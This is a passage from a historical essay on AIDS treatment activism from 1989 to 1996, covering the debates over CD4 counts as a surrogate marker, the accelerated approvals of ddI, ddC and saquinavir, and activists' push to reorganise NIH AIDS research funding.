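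Thomas Merigan, the Stanford researcher who blamed early access to ddI for slowing its trials, wrote the other article, "You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks". He praised the new partnership between patients, their advocates and investigators. He wrote that every arm of a trial should offer patients as good a chance as the best available care, and that nobody should have to go without treatment for opportunistic infections. He wanted entry criteria to be as broad as the science allowed. He also thought researchers should change a trial if outside evidence showed that patients would do better with different care. Merigan ran trials himself, so his support was harder for other investigators to dismiss than the statisticians' was.

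Little of this was new to cancer researchers, who already commonly used broader entry criteria and allowed other medicines. The National Cancer Institute also had a program that let community doctors enroll patients in its trials. Smith said statisticians had been trying to make many of these points for years before the activists came along. Ellenberg agreed that the activists wanted "pretty much" what the statisticians wanted, and had been confident that the investigators would eventually agree. The activists seem to have sped this up, but it's hard to know by how much because NIAID was also bringing in experienced cancer statisticians from Harvard at the time.

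Byar said that readers found his article unexciting because they "knew that stuff already". He replied that if they knew it, there was plenty of evidence that they weren't using it. Some still weren't using it three years later, in December 1993, when Harrington wrote that many of the activists' first criticisms of the ACTG's research "remain relevant".

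## CD4 counts, faster approval and changed minds, 1989–1996

By 1990 activists and statisticians largely agreed about who should be able to join an AIDS trial, but they still had to settle what a trial should measure. The usual endpoints for an antiviral drug were death and new opportunistic infections, so a trial couldn't finish until enough participants had died or fallen ill. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* called these studies "dinosaur trials" and complained that they measured a drug's effect by what happened to people who weren't taking it. He and many other activists wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for illness or death, and the obvious candidate was the CD4 count.

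An FDA advisory committee accepted CD4 counts as evidence that a drug worked in 1991, and the agency soon approved two drugs largely on that basis. By the summer of 1993, two large trials had made those decisions look much less sound. Some of the New York activists who had pushed hardest for faster approval then began to ask for larger and stricter trials.

### Predicting illness and testing a drug

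Blood pressure is the standard example of a marker that works. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. So a new blood pressure drug only has to lower the pressure. In 1989 nobody had comparable evidence for any marker in AIDS, although people with low CD4 counts clearly got sick sooner. Fauci, who favored using the count, said that "nobody can make it without CD4 cells". Martin Delaney of Project Inform called its value "intuitively correct".

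Ellenberg objected that a marker can predict how a patient will do without showing what a drug will do for that patient. Suppose 20 percent of people with low counts fall seriously ill within a year, compared with 5 percent of people with high counts. A new drug moves half of the low-count patients into the high group. If the count captures everything the drug does, the risk for these patients as a whole drops from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. But suppose the drug also has side effects that add ten percentage points to everyone's risk. Then 22.5 percent fall ill, more than the 20 percent who would have without the drug. Patients with high counts still do better than those with low counts, and the drug has still raised counts, so a researcher who looked only at the counts would think it was working.

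Something similar had just happened in heart disease. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppressed the irregular beats seemed likely to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who didn't. An FDA official said the drugs had tripled the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest. The statistician Thomas Fleming raised this trial at an Institute of Medicine meeting on AIDS markers in September 1989. Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs* reports that he warned a drug could raise CD4 counts and still have an "overall detrimental effect". The meeting ended without agreement on any marker.

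That same year another statistician, Ross Prentice, set out what a marker would have to do to replace the real endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a later review of statistical methods for judging markers, gives his two main conditions, which in simplified notation are:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S) and λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the real endpoint, such as death, at time t. S is the record of the marker up to that time, and Z is the treatment group. The first condition means that once you know a patient's CD4 counts, knowing whether the patient took the drug doesn't help you predict the risk of death any better. The second means that the counts must help predict that risk. The imaginary drug above fails the first condition because, at any given count, the risk is ten points higher for people taking it.

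Prentice's conditions are hard to use. Checking them requires a trial with many deaths or illnesses, the kind of trial the marker was meant to replace. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a recent guide for researchers who use such markers, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". A marker that meets the conditions for one drug may fail them for another with different side effects.

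Markers can also make a good drug look useless. In *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994), David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, described a trial of gamma interferon in children with a rare immune disorder. Within weeks, researchers saw that the drug hadn't changed the laboratory measures they expected it to improve. They continued the trial anyway, and after a year the children on the drug had clearly had fewer infections.

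### Treating people before they were ill

In the summer of 1989 NIAID announced results from two placebo-controlled trials of AZT in people who didn't yet have AIDS. In trial 016, which enrolled 713 people with early symptoms, 36 people on placebo developed AIDS, compared with 14 on AZT. Trial 019 was Paul Volberding's study of about 1,500 people with no symptoms and CD4 counts below 500. Over an average of 55 weeks, 33 people on placebo developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose of AZT and 14 on a high dose. CD4 counts also rose on AZT.

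These trials had counted illness, so they didn't depend on a marker, but they were short. Volberding and his co-authors warned that the benefit might disappear with time, particularly if the virus became resistant, and that AZT might delay AIDS without lengthening life. Ellen Cooper of the FDA noticed that the great majority of participants had stayed well whichever pill they took. She wasn't sure it made sense to give a toxic drug to hundreds of thousands of fairly healthy people to protect a small fraction of them each year.

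In March 1990, the FDA nevertheless extended AZT's approval to everyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500. That added an estimated 600,000 Americans to a market of about 50,000 people living with AIDS. Project Inform said the results should silence AZT's opponents, many of whom were in New York.

British and French researchers decided to continue a similar trial, called Concorde. They didn't think 019 had lasted long enough to show whether early treatment was worthwhile, but they let participants switch to AZT if they no longer wanted to risk getting the placebo. Martin Hirsch, one of the American investigators, said his colleagues could never have done this. If they had withheld the results, he said, "we would have been strung up on trees".

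### The votes on CD4 counts, ddI and ddC

The FDA's antiviral advisory committee met in February 1991 to decide whether CD4 counts were good enough evidence for approving drugs. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalyzed the original placebo trial of AZT. Patients whose counts rose on AZT did better than those whose counts didn't, which seemed to support using the marker. But AZT had helped people more than the rise in their counts could explain, so CD4 counts did not meet Prentice's first condition. The unexplained effect of AZT was a benefit, but with another drug it could be harm.

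Delaney thought it was enough that the CD4 count predicted a good part of the benefit. He told the committee that trials with survival as the endpoint were becoming impossible, because fewer and fewer people would stay in a study for two or three years while newer drugs appeared. He had a point, though Project Inform's own meetings and newsletter probably contributed to the problem by keeping patients up to date on those drugs.

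The committee voted unanimously to accept CD4 counts for AZT and its chemical relatives. David Barr of ACT UP admitted that "maybe a year down the road we'll find we made a mistake", but said the alternative was no treatment. Cooper, who had resigned from the FDA two months earlier, warned Delaney that he could do himself "more harm than good".

The first drug to benefit was ddI. According to Kessler, Bristol-Myers applied for approval with only Phase 1 studies of 170 adults and 98 children. The FDA supplemented these with what he called "a highly unorthodox peek" at a controlled trial still under way, in which long-term AZT users either stayed on it or switched to ddI. Harrington (1996) reports in *Access versus Answers* that after eight weeks, CD4 counts had risen by about 15 among those who switched and had kept falling among those who stayed on AZT.

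In July 1991 the committee voted five to two for approval. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard physician, voted no because she thought approval would encourage other companies to apply with inadequate data. The statistician Paul Meier voted yes but worried that the FDA was "ratcheting down" a good standard. The FDA approved ddI that October. The following April the finished trial showed that people who switched had done better, although Harrington calls the benefit "only modest".

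The committee was considering ddC at the same April 1992 meeting, and the good news about ddI gave it more confidence in CD4 counts. The enthusiasm for ddC came from trial 106, a study of AZT and ddC taken together, which Margaret Fischl and Douglas Richman had reported in June 1990. They had designed it to find a safe dose, with 56 participants divided among six regimens, about nine on each, and no control group. CD4 counts rose by an average of about 120 in people taking the higher doses, much more than on any earlier treatment.

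A larger trial of the combination, 155, was already under way, but many patients didn't wait for it. Chemists could make ddC cheaply from common ingredients, and buyers' clubs were soon selling it. One club's director estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking the unofficial version by late 1991. Some doctors gave patients the clubs' telephone numbers and monitored them for side effects. The FDA tested the pills and found that some contained no ddC and others contained ten times the recommended dose, enough to risk permanent nerve damage.

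The official evidence was also poor. ddC's manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, relied mostly on small studies of CD4 counts. Harrington writes that in the one solid trial that counted deaths, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The committee rejected ddC as a treatment on its own but voted eight to three to approve it in combination with AZT.

Mark Harrington was the community representative at that meeting. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001), he recalls that activists had debated the drug at length in a hotel room the night before. By then he knew enough to judge the data for himself, and he saw no evidence that ddC was safe or effective. He voted for the combination anyway, because he thought his job was to represent the community and most of the activists wanted the drug.

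ddC became the first drug approved under a new policy, accelerated approval, which Kessler had announced a week before the meeting and the FDA made final in December 1992. A company could sell a drug for a life-threatening disease if the drug improved a marker that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then had to complete further studies, and if these showed no benefit, the FDA would withdraw the drug. Kessler said this would put "the genie back in the bottle". Others doubted that the FDA would ever take away one of only three approved drugs against HIV.

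### Concorde and trial 155

The Concorde trial's first results appeared in *The Lancet* on April 1, 1993. The researchers had assigned 877 people without symptoms to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo until they developed symptoms. CD4 counts were higher in the immediate group. After three years, 92 percent of the immediate group and 93 percent of the deferred group were alive, and the two groups had progressed to AIDS at similar rates.

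Concorde didn't really contradict trial 019. Its researchers had also seen signs of an early benefit, which disappeared as the trial went on. When Volberding's team followed the 019 participants for longer, they too found that the benefit was temporary and that starting AZT early didn't help people live longer.

American researchers and West Coast activists had two reasonable objections. Concorde had used twice the dose that was standard by then, and 282 people in the deferred group had switched to AZT before they had symptoms. Concorde's researchers still counted these people in the deferred group to keep the comparison randomized, so, as with pill-sharing, a real benefit would have been harder to see. Concorde therefore couldn't rule out a modest benefit from early treatment, but it did show that one group could have higher CD4 counts for years without living longer.

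James argued that researchers should ask whether the individual patients whose counts rose on AZT had done better, rather than compare average counts. Tsiatis had made a similar comparison in 1991. But patients aren't randomly assigned to have rising counts, so those whose counts rose may have been healthier from the start.

Harrington found this mistake in an Army study of an experimental vaccine meant to treat people who already had HIV. The researchers divided their thirty patients into "responders" and "nonresponders" and suggested that the vaccine had slowed the loss of CD4 cells in the responders. But the responders had begun with higher counts. Congress gave the Army $20 million for a large trial of the vaccine anyway.

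The results of trial 155 came out at the international AIDS conference in Berlin in June 1993. Its 1,001 participants had already been taking AZT, and Fischl's team had assigned them to stay on it, switch to ddC or take both. During the trial, 42 percent of those on AZT, 43 percent of those on ddC and 39 percent of those on both died or became seriously ill. Chance could easily explain differences that small. CD4 counts had risen more on the combination, as in trial 106, but this hadn't kept people well.

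Fischl emphasized that the combination seemed to help participants who started with CD4 counts between 150 and 300. Activists objected that she was picking out a favorable subgroup after the main comparison had failed. Barr shouted, "You have staked your career on these drugs. I have staked my life." Fischl's team later replied that they had chosen the subgroups a year earlier, before looking at the main results, which fairly answers that objection. Harrington had a better one, that the favored subgroup had only 15.5 percent of the trial's illnesses and deaths, so chance was most likely to distort its results. Among people with the lowest counts, more had died on the combination.

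Ellenberg praised the activists' suspicion of subgroup analyses and said they had become "very methodologically astute". Hirsch, who had worked on the trial, thought the statisticians' rules were hiding something useful. Many participants had stopped taking their pills because of side effects but were still counted in their original groups. When the team analyzed only the time people spent on the drugs, the combination did better. The team conceded in the published report that this kind of analysis was known to be biased.

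Trial 155 was also too small to settle the question. If the combination reduced serious illness and death from 42 to 39 percent, a trial would need about 4,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, by the formula from the pill-sharing example. Trial 155 had about a thousand people in total. A difference of three percentage points might matter to patients who had no better drug, but the researchers had no good way to tell whether it was real.

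### The argument for larger trials

In his December 1993 report, Harrington blamed the disappointing results on poor drugs, poor markers and poor trials. Trial designers couldn't invent better drugs, he argued, but they could design trials that gave clear answers about the existing ones. Most of the ACTG's trials could detect only dramatic benefits. He thought a trial of early treatment might need several thousand people to find a difference of 15 to 30 percent between groups.

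He also criticized the ACTG for losing track of its participants. In the second part of Trial 019, for people with CD4 counts above 500, researchers were still following only 456 of the original 1,620 participants by 1993. Concorde's researchers knew what had happened to almost all of their participants. Harrington wanted to move the large, late-stage trials to NIAID's network of community clinics, where doctors would collect a few facts about each patient and count illnesses and deaths. By his figures, the community network had enrolled a third as many patients as the ACTG, in half the time and at a tenth of the cost.

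In the same report, Harrington mocked researchers for testing three drugs together before they had shown that two were better than one. His criticism of the evidence was fair, but three-drug combinations later proved to be an effective treatment.

Harrington and his allies had also lost patience with the companies. Roche never carried out the follow-up studies it had promised for ddC. Harrington thought a drug's maker had much less reason to find out whether it worked once it was on sale. In May 1994 the advisory committee considered d4T, another relative of AZT. Cotton, who now chaired the committee, asked an FDA official whether evidence was required, and the official said no. She then asked whether evidence was allowed, and the official said yes. The FDA approved d4T soon afterward.

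### The dispute over saquinavir

Saquinavir, made by Roche, was the first protease inhibitor to enter clinical trials. These drugs block the enzyme HIV uses to finish assembling new virus particles, a later step than the one AZT blocks. Harrington had worried about saquinavir since 1992, when an ACTG committee discussed its trial, number 229. Roche hadn't tested the drug up to the highest tolerable dose, and little of it seemed to reach the blood. Harrington recalls that when he kept asking about this, Thomas Merigan, the committee's chair, and the trial's leader went into the hallway with Roche's representative to look at some papers, then came back and said the dose was fine.

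Trial 229 gave 302 people AZT with ddC, AZT with saquinavir, or all three drugs for 24 weeks. The three-drug combination raised CD4 counts and lowered virus levels the most, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether anyone stayed healthier. POZ's *Protease, inhibited* describes a stranger result in the two-drug groups, where CD4 counts rose more with saquinavir but virus levels in the blood fell more with ddC. In 1994 Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval.

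Harrington, Barr and six others wrote to Kessler on June 16 and asked him not to invite the application yet. Four of them belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which members of the Treatment and Data Committee had formed after leaving ACT UP. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) argues that people with AIDS needed enough information to weigh a drug's risks and benefits. Without it, they might lose years of life by refusing a good drug or die sooner by taking a bad one. The letter also warns that once the FDA approved saquinavir, researchers would feel obliged to compare every new protease inhibitor with it, although nobody knew whether it worked.

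They proposed a large trial comparing two doses of saquinavir with a placebo in people with CD4 counts below 500. Participants could also take AZT or any related drug, so nobody would have to go without treatment to join. People with counts below 50, or for whom the standard drugs had failed, could get saquinavir separately.

Kessler called their request to slow down "an extraordinary plea". He remembered activists climbing the walls of the FDA building a few years earlier to demand drugs that had "barely moved out of the test tube".

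Roche faxed the letter to activist groups around the country, and many were furious. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* reports that more than fifty organizations united to defend accelerated approval. Harrington later admitted that TAG should have consulted other activists before sending the letter.

Peter Staley, one of TAG's founders, defended the proposed trial, which he said would involve 18,000 people, in a 1995 POZ essay, *Start Making Sense*. He wrote that earlier trials could detect only "home runs", drugs at least 50 percent better than AZT. If the available drugs were "singles and doubles", patients could still gain a lot by combining them, but only if someone found out which ones worked. Staley described himself as a well-informed gay white man with a good doctor, able to make his own guesses about new drugs, but most people with HIV weren't in that position. In the Medicaid clinics of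 New York, Newark and Miami, he wrote, patients usually got AZT until they couldn't tolerate it or died. He asked activists to give up some early access to benefit people with HIV as a whole.

Activists who put access first thought TAG had lost touch with patients who were running out of time. Brenda Lein, now at Project Inform, said she answered hotline calls from "people who want access". G'dali Braverman thought some activists had begun "to think like a scientist" and forgotten that patients needed an option now. Steve Visscher, a New Yorker whose health improved after he added saquinavir to two other drugs, told POZ that without it "I could be dead waiting" for the next drugs.

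Activists from the rural South also gave evidence against Staley's claim that early approval helped only the well-connected. They told Kessler that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe experimental drugs was a day's journey away, so approval was the only practical way for their members to get a new drug. But Kessler reported that 85 percent of the people who received d4T before its approval were white, which suggests that early access outside trials mostly reached the patients Staley had in mind.

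Another objection was that large trials wasted effort, because a really good drug would show its benefit in a small one. Harrington answered that nobody could count on such a drug turning up. In 1994 both sides were guessing about the future.

It's unclear how much difference the letter made. Harrington credits it with helping to prevent approval in 1994, but Staley wrote that the FDA had already told Roche its application was premature. TAG had more visible influence on the trials that followed. According to Harrington, Roche doubled one of its main trials to 3,000 people, and Abbott, which was developing the protease inhibitor ritonavir, used a design that TAG had proposed.

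The activists partly reconciled. TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee signed a joint petition for early access to the protease inhibitors, which POZ called a truce. The companies said they couldn't make enough of the drugs and held lotteries, which 18,500 people entered for about 3,600 places.

In September 1994, TAG set out its conditions for supporting accelerated approval. Harrington (1995) repeated them in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE brand Saquinavir* when Roche finally applied. TAG wanted good data on CD4 counts and virus levels, an acceptable safety record, an early access program, and trials already under way that could show whether the drug delayed illness or death. By then nearly everyone, including TAG, wanted saquinavir approved, and the FDA approved it in December 1995.

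### Viral load and the combinations of 1996

Meanwhile, new tests gave researchers a better marker, viral load, which is the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. The tests showed that the virus was never really dormant and made hundreds of millions of new particles a day, even in people who felt well. Many of these particles contained copying errors, some of which made the virus resistant to a drug. David Ho, an AIDS researcher, concluded that any single drug was "doomed to fail". Several strong drugs together could work, because the virus would need several particular mutations at once to escape them all. Resistance also helps explain the Concorde results, since AZT taken alone could raise CD4 counts for a while and then stop controlling the virus.

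Fauci thought viral load was a better marker than the CD4 count. Viral load measured what the drugs were supposed to change, and it responded within days. TAG was wary of yet another marker that companies and researchers were promoting, and wanted large trials to test it together with the new drugs.

Abbott's trial of ritonavir came close to doing this. It assigned 1,090 people with advanced AIDS to ritonavir or a placebo, and both groups could also take AZT or a related drug. In early 1996 Abbott reported that 4.8 percent of people on ritonavir had died, compared with 8.4 percent on placebo. Ritonavir also reduced the virus much more than saquinavir had. The FDA gave it full approval within days of the committee's recommendation. Merck's indinavir, which had only marker data, received accelerated approval a few weeks later. Viral load fell by 99 percent or more in many people who took the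 new drugs in combination.

The ritonavir trial showed that a study could count deaths, let patients choose their other medicines and still finish quickly, as TAG had argued, and that a strong drug could be shown to work without enrolling 18,000 people, as TAG's critics had argued. It also made it much more believable that a large fall in viral load meant longer life, though it couldn't show when people without symptoms should start treatment.

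Saquinavir itself is harder to judge. The body absorbed no more than 4 percent of the approved dose, and in one study half of the people taking it with other drugs developed resistant virus within a year. Harrington argues that if the FDA had approved it in 1994, thousands of people would have developed resistance that also made ritonavir and indinavir useless to them. That is plausible, but in early 1996 experts still disagreed about how often resistance to saquinavir also made the virus resistant to the other drugs. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, taken with a drug related to AZT, prolonged survival in people with advanced disease. Some people who died during 1995 might have lived long enough to take the better drugs if they had been able to get saquinavir.

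### How often companies confirm the benefit

Accelerated approval is still used, now largely for cancer drugs, and companies still often fail to do the follow-up studies on time. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) reports that nearly half of the uses for which the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were recent, so the share that will never have one is probably lower. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) notes concerns that some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate marker, and that the FDA has been slow to withdraw approvals when a trial fails.

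*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examines cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Confirmatory trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years to complete, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Large benefits take less time to detect, and companies may also work faster when they expect good results.

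## From trial design to immunology and research policy, 1991–1996

Faster approval was of limited use while the drugs were weak. At the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam in July 1992, Mark Harrington repeated five questions about AZT that another activist, Mike Barr, had just put to a national commission. Barr had asked whether anyone knew how the drug might work, when to start it, what dose to take, whether it extended life, and whether a patient was better off taking it at all. He answered no to each. He was exaggerating, since the first AZT trial had shown that the drug kept very sick people alive for at least some months. But he was right that nobody knew when to start, as the Concorde results showed the following spring.

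In *Pathogenesis Activism* (1992), the text of a speech, Harrington asked what the point of speeding up approval was if patients only got more "mediocre, toxic, expensive" relatives of AZT. He thought there was no cure because nobody understood how HIV made the immune system collapse. Activists would have to learn immunology as they had learned trial design.

### The virus in the lymph nodes

Some laboratory strains of HIV killed helper T cells readily, but in blood samples from people with HIV, only a small fraction of these cells seemed to be infected. That seemed too few to explain so much damage to the immune system, and it had encouraged doubts that HIV caused AIDS at all. Researchers who had no such doubts considered several indirect ways T cells might die. Infected cells might fuse with healthy ones. The immune system might destroy its own cells while trying to clear the virus, or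 wear itself out through years of constant activity. Healthy cells might also be receiving signals to self-destruct.

The answer mattered for treatment. If the virus killed T cells directly, patients needed better antiviral drugs. If the immune system was doing much of the killing, a drug that suppressed it might help, and a vaccine meant to stimulate it in people who already had HIV might make them sicker.

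Harrington complained that researchers relied too much on strains of HIV grown in the laboratory for years. His example was soluble CD4, a drug made of free-floating copies of the protein that HIV attaches to on T cells. The copies were supposed to act as decoys, and several companies had put millions of dollars into the idea. Then in 1990 David Ho showed that virus taken from patients was 100 to 1,000 times less susceptible to the drug than laboratory strains. Harrington argued that doing this experiment first would have saved years.

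Researchers had also mostly studied blood, which is easy to collect. Immune cells gather in the lymph nodes, where they encounter microbes, and in 1991 Fauci had presented evidence that the nodes held ten to a hundred times as much HIV as blood. Activists were demanding more studies of tissue, so Harrington, who had HIV, decided to provide some of his own. In April 1992 he had a walnut-sized lymph node removed from under his left arm at St. Luke's hospital in New York. His CD4 count was 660, within the normal range, but his doctor later phoned to say that the node was "crammed with virus".

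Cecil Fox of Yale stained slices of the node for Fauci and Giuseppe Pantaleo at NIAID, using a probe that binds to HIV's RNA. Harrington showed the slides in Amsterdam. The brightest areas were the germinal centers, where antibody-making cells mature. There, a mesh of follicular dendritic cells holds captured microbes on its surface for the antibody-making cells to recognize. The mesh was covered with HIV, but only scattered T cells were infected. Harrington told the audience that the probe marked only cells that were making virus. That doesn't quite fit his own description of the mesh, because a probe for viral RNA would also detect finished virus particles stuck to it.

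The slides showed why blood tests had found so little virus in someone who seemed healthy. They didn't show how the T cells died, since most of those in the node weren't infected either. Gregg Gonsalves, another member of TAG, had interviewed thirty-six AIDS scientists in the spring of 1993. His *Basic Research on HIV Infection* (1993) described the sequence that the lymph node studies suggested. After a burst of virus in the blood, a strong immune response clears most of it, and HIV collects on the mesh in the nodes. Over the years the mesh breaks down, and virus spills back into the blood.

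Nobody knew what destroyed the mesh. Several scientists suspected killer T cells or cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. Gonsalves noted that none of them had suggested antibodies, although antibodies coated the trapped virus. Some also reminded him that researchers had noticed the lymph node damage early in the epidemic and then turned to other topics.

Harrington found being a research subject unsettling. He had questions about his own tissue that no one had looked into, such as whether it contained particular cytokines, and he advised future volunteers to negotiate beforehand what they would get in return. He had further biopsies, and CancerNetwork describes a 1998 talk in Geneva in which he compared nodes taken before and after he began combination treatment.

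### Reading 2,625 grants

In the same months, Harrington and Gonsalves were reviewing everything the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on AIDS, about $800 million in the 1991 fiscal year. They had no science degrees and no panel of specialists. Derek Link, another activist, had suggested the project. An expert committee of the National Academies had recently declined a similar job while preparing *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). The committee decided that a detailed evaluation of the research agenda would need specialists from many fields, and that it lacked the time and resources.

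They started at the Office of AIDS Research, which was supposed to coordinate the work of the NIH's eighteen institutes, centers and divisions. Its staff gave them a 750-page list of 2,625 grants and contracts to outside researchers and two boxes of abstracts. The list and the abstracts came from databases that didn't quite match, so the two men ticked off the entries by hand. They also collected budgets going back to 1982, asked each institute for its plans, and compared the directors' requests for the coming year with what was left after each level of government had cut them. Much of this work was closer to auditing than to immunology, and it suited people whose movement had begun by requesting boxes of government records.

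Gonsalves and Harrington (1992), in *AIDS Research at the NIH*, reported that drug and vaccine development took about 52 percent of the NIH's AIDS research money, while laboratory work on the virus, the immune system and animal models got about 26 percent. The panels of scientists who reviewed grant proposals judged each one on its merits, without considering whether the NIH as a whole was neglecting something. Six institutes ran trials, with little contact between their networks. The Office of AIDS Research could ask an institute to spend money on AIDS but couldn't make it do so. For 1993, the directors asked for $1.33 billion. President Bush cut that to $873 million, an increase of 3.8 percent over the previous year, when research costs were expected to rise by 5.1 percent.

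At least one of their figures can't be right. They wrote that the government was spending $105 on research for every child with AIDS and $1 for every adult, and that Congress had set aside $40 million for research on children. At $105 each, $40 million would cover about 380,000 children, but the United States had counted only a few thousand with AIDS. They may have meant that spending per child was 105 times as high.

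They openly acknowledged a larger weakness in the review: they had no objective way to tell which projects were good. Many "look good on paper", they wrote, or the projects wouldn't have been funded. The review was therefore much better evidence of where the money went than of whether the science deserved funding.

Experts had already reached some of the same conclusions. The National Academies report found that basic research had fallen from about 43 percent of the NIH's AIDS spending in 1983 to 31 percent in 1990. Activists were partly responsible for the emphasis on trials, because they had spent five years demanding more of them. But the same report described the coordination of AIDS research as "unprecedented (for NIH)", which is hard to reconcile with the activists' view that nobody was in charge. The disagreement was partly about what counts as coordination, since officials met often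 and shared information, but none of them could move money from one institute to another.

Gonsalves and Harrington wanted to give the Office of AIDS Research that power. They said its director should then not also run an institute, because it would be unfair for the head of one institute to take money from the others. Fauci held both jobs at the time. They also proposed doubling the whole NIH budget to $16 billion, funding 40 percent of applications for basic AIDS research, scoring researchers on their results, and setting up a task force on how HIV damages the immune system.

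The thirty-six scientists Gonsalves interviewed the following spring supported much of this. They said that most of them spent 30 to 40 percent of their time writing grant applications, and that only about 12 percent of applications for the standard individual grant succeeded. Many thought the field had studied the virus in laboratory dishes for too long and neglected the patient's immune response. They were also scathing about the ACTG, and Gonsalves summed up their view of it as a "colossal mess." Basic scientists weren't neutral, because they competed with the trials for money. Gonsalves still largely agreed with them, even though activists had spent years trying to improve the network.

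### The 1993 law and its opponents

Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 gave the proposal a chance of becoming law. A bill to reauthorize the NIH had stalled under Bush in a dispute over fetal tissue research, and Democrats planned to reintroduce it at once. According to Harrington's *Once We Were Warriors*, aides to Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman arranged to include TAG's reforms. The Office of AIDS Research would get a full-time director, who would write a yearly plan for all the NIH's AIDS research and divide the AIDS budget among the institutes according to that plan.

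The institute directors were alarmed. They met and suggested that Bernadine Healy, the NIH's director, propose a year-long study of the idea, which would probably have killed it. Healy forwarded their letter, without endorsing it, to the incoming health secretary, Donna Shalala, who later supported the bill. Several scientific societies testified against the bill on February 3, 1993. Harrington says that certain institute directors had arranged this testimony, but the societies may well have objected anyway.

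Cancer researchers worried that a separate authority for AIDS might harm research on other diseases. The Cancer Letter's *Activists To Seek $660 Million For Breast Cancer Research* reports that the National Cancer Advisory Board passed a resolution of concern, asking that the change "not impact or weaken" such research. Harold Varmus, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the genes behind cancer, also opposed the reform. The National Library of Medicine's *Basic Science and Congressional Politics* describes his general view that "wars" on complex diseases, including AIDS, wasted people and money. He thought the campaign against polio had worked because scientists in the 1950s already knew the virus and had the methods to immunize people against it.

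Varmus and TAG agreed that basic research was the way forward but disagreed about whether anyone could usefully direct it from the center. His caution was reasonable, because nobody could say in 1993 which line of work would lead to a treatment. But TAG was asking for less than Larry Kramer, whose foreword to the 1992 review called for a crash program like the Manhattan Project. One of the scientists Gonsalves interviewed said of that idea that "the same people in charge with more power is frightening". Under TAG's plan, scientists would still propose and review most experiments.

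Two other researchers, Ho and Mathilde Krim, testified for the bill. Harrington thought Ho was brave to testify, since the NIH might have retaliated. Ho and Krim then helped TAG recruit AIDS researchers around the country to write to Congress. A House committee voted to keep the office's power over the budget, by a margin of one. Congress also added an amendment barring immigrants with HIV, which TAG thought racist but couldn't stop. Clinton signed the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* on June 10, while activists in Berlin were hearing the bad news about Concorde and trial 155.

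Clinton then chose Varmus to run the NIH. By Harrington's account, Varmus found on arrival that the AIDS program really was poorly coordinated, and he had to support the administration's policy regardless. In 1994 he appointed William Paul, a leading immunologist, to head the Office of AIDS Research. Paul had the biologist Arnold Levine assemble more than a hundred outside experts to review all of the NIH's AIDS research, a job that the National Academies committee had turned down and that two activists had attempted with boxes of abstracts. Gonsalves served on one of the panels. The experts finished in March 1996, and the NIH called the result the first comprehensive review of its kind.

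Opposition continued in 1995, when the House Appropriations Committee voted to send AIDS money straight to the institutes again. Fauci publicly criticized both the single budget and the Levine review, according to Treatment Action Group's (TAG's) *Washington Woes*. He knew the program better than almost anyone, but he also ran the institute with the most AIDS money to lose. Three Nobel laureates defended the office. TAG's *House Republican Plan Calls for AIDS Research Dollars to Be Mixed* cites a separate review of the National Cancer Institute, by Paul Calabresi and the Nobel laureate Michael Bishop, which found that much of the institute's AIDS money went to work barely related to AIDS. This was good evidence for TAG's original complaint. Under a 1996 compromise, the office kept control of the money and gained the power to move 3 percent of it between institutes for a year.

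### Contributions to the science and to its funding

The activists had much more effect on how the NIH managed AIDS research than on what scientists knew about HIV. Harrington provided some tissue for the lymph node studies and brought them a large audience, but Fauci had presented the main finding the year before, and scientists did the analysis. Gonsalves raised a sensible question about antibodies but left others to test it. Harrington came closest to doing research himself when he wrote a placebo-controlled trial of pentoxifylline for a community research group in New York. Pentoxifylline, a circulation drug that reduces the cytokine TNF, never became an AIDS treatment.

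They were right about some treatments and wrong about others. Gonsalves and Harrington wanted the NIH to screen large numbers of compounds to find ones that blocked cytokines, and they dismissed 3TC as another imitation of AZT. By 1996, 3TC was part of many of the three-drug combinations that finally controlled HIV, and drugs aimed at the immune system had achieved little. But Harrington was right in 1992 that the virus would become resistant to AZT and its relatives, and that patients needed drugs that worked in cells already infected, as the protease inhibitors did.

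He had also been realistic about what activists could offer. He said in Amsterdam that their claim to expertise in trials "came out of lived experience", and that most of them couldn't claim the same for basic research. He hoped they could push scientists to work together and push Congress for money. Los Angeles Times (1994) credited the reorganization of the NIH's AIDS research to "intense criticism by activists and some scientists", which seems fair. The scientists' support was important because the bill passed in committee by only one vote, and would probably have failed with only activists behind it. The NIH's AIDS budget reached $1.4 billion by 1996, though a new president had at least as much to do with that as TAG did.

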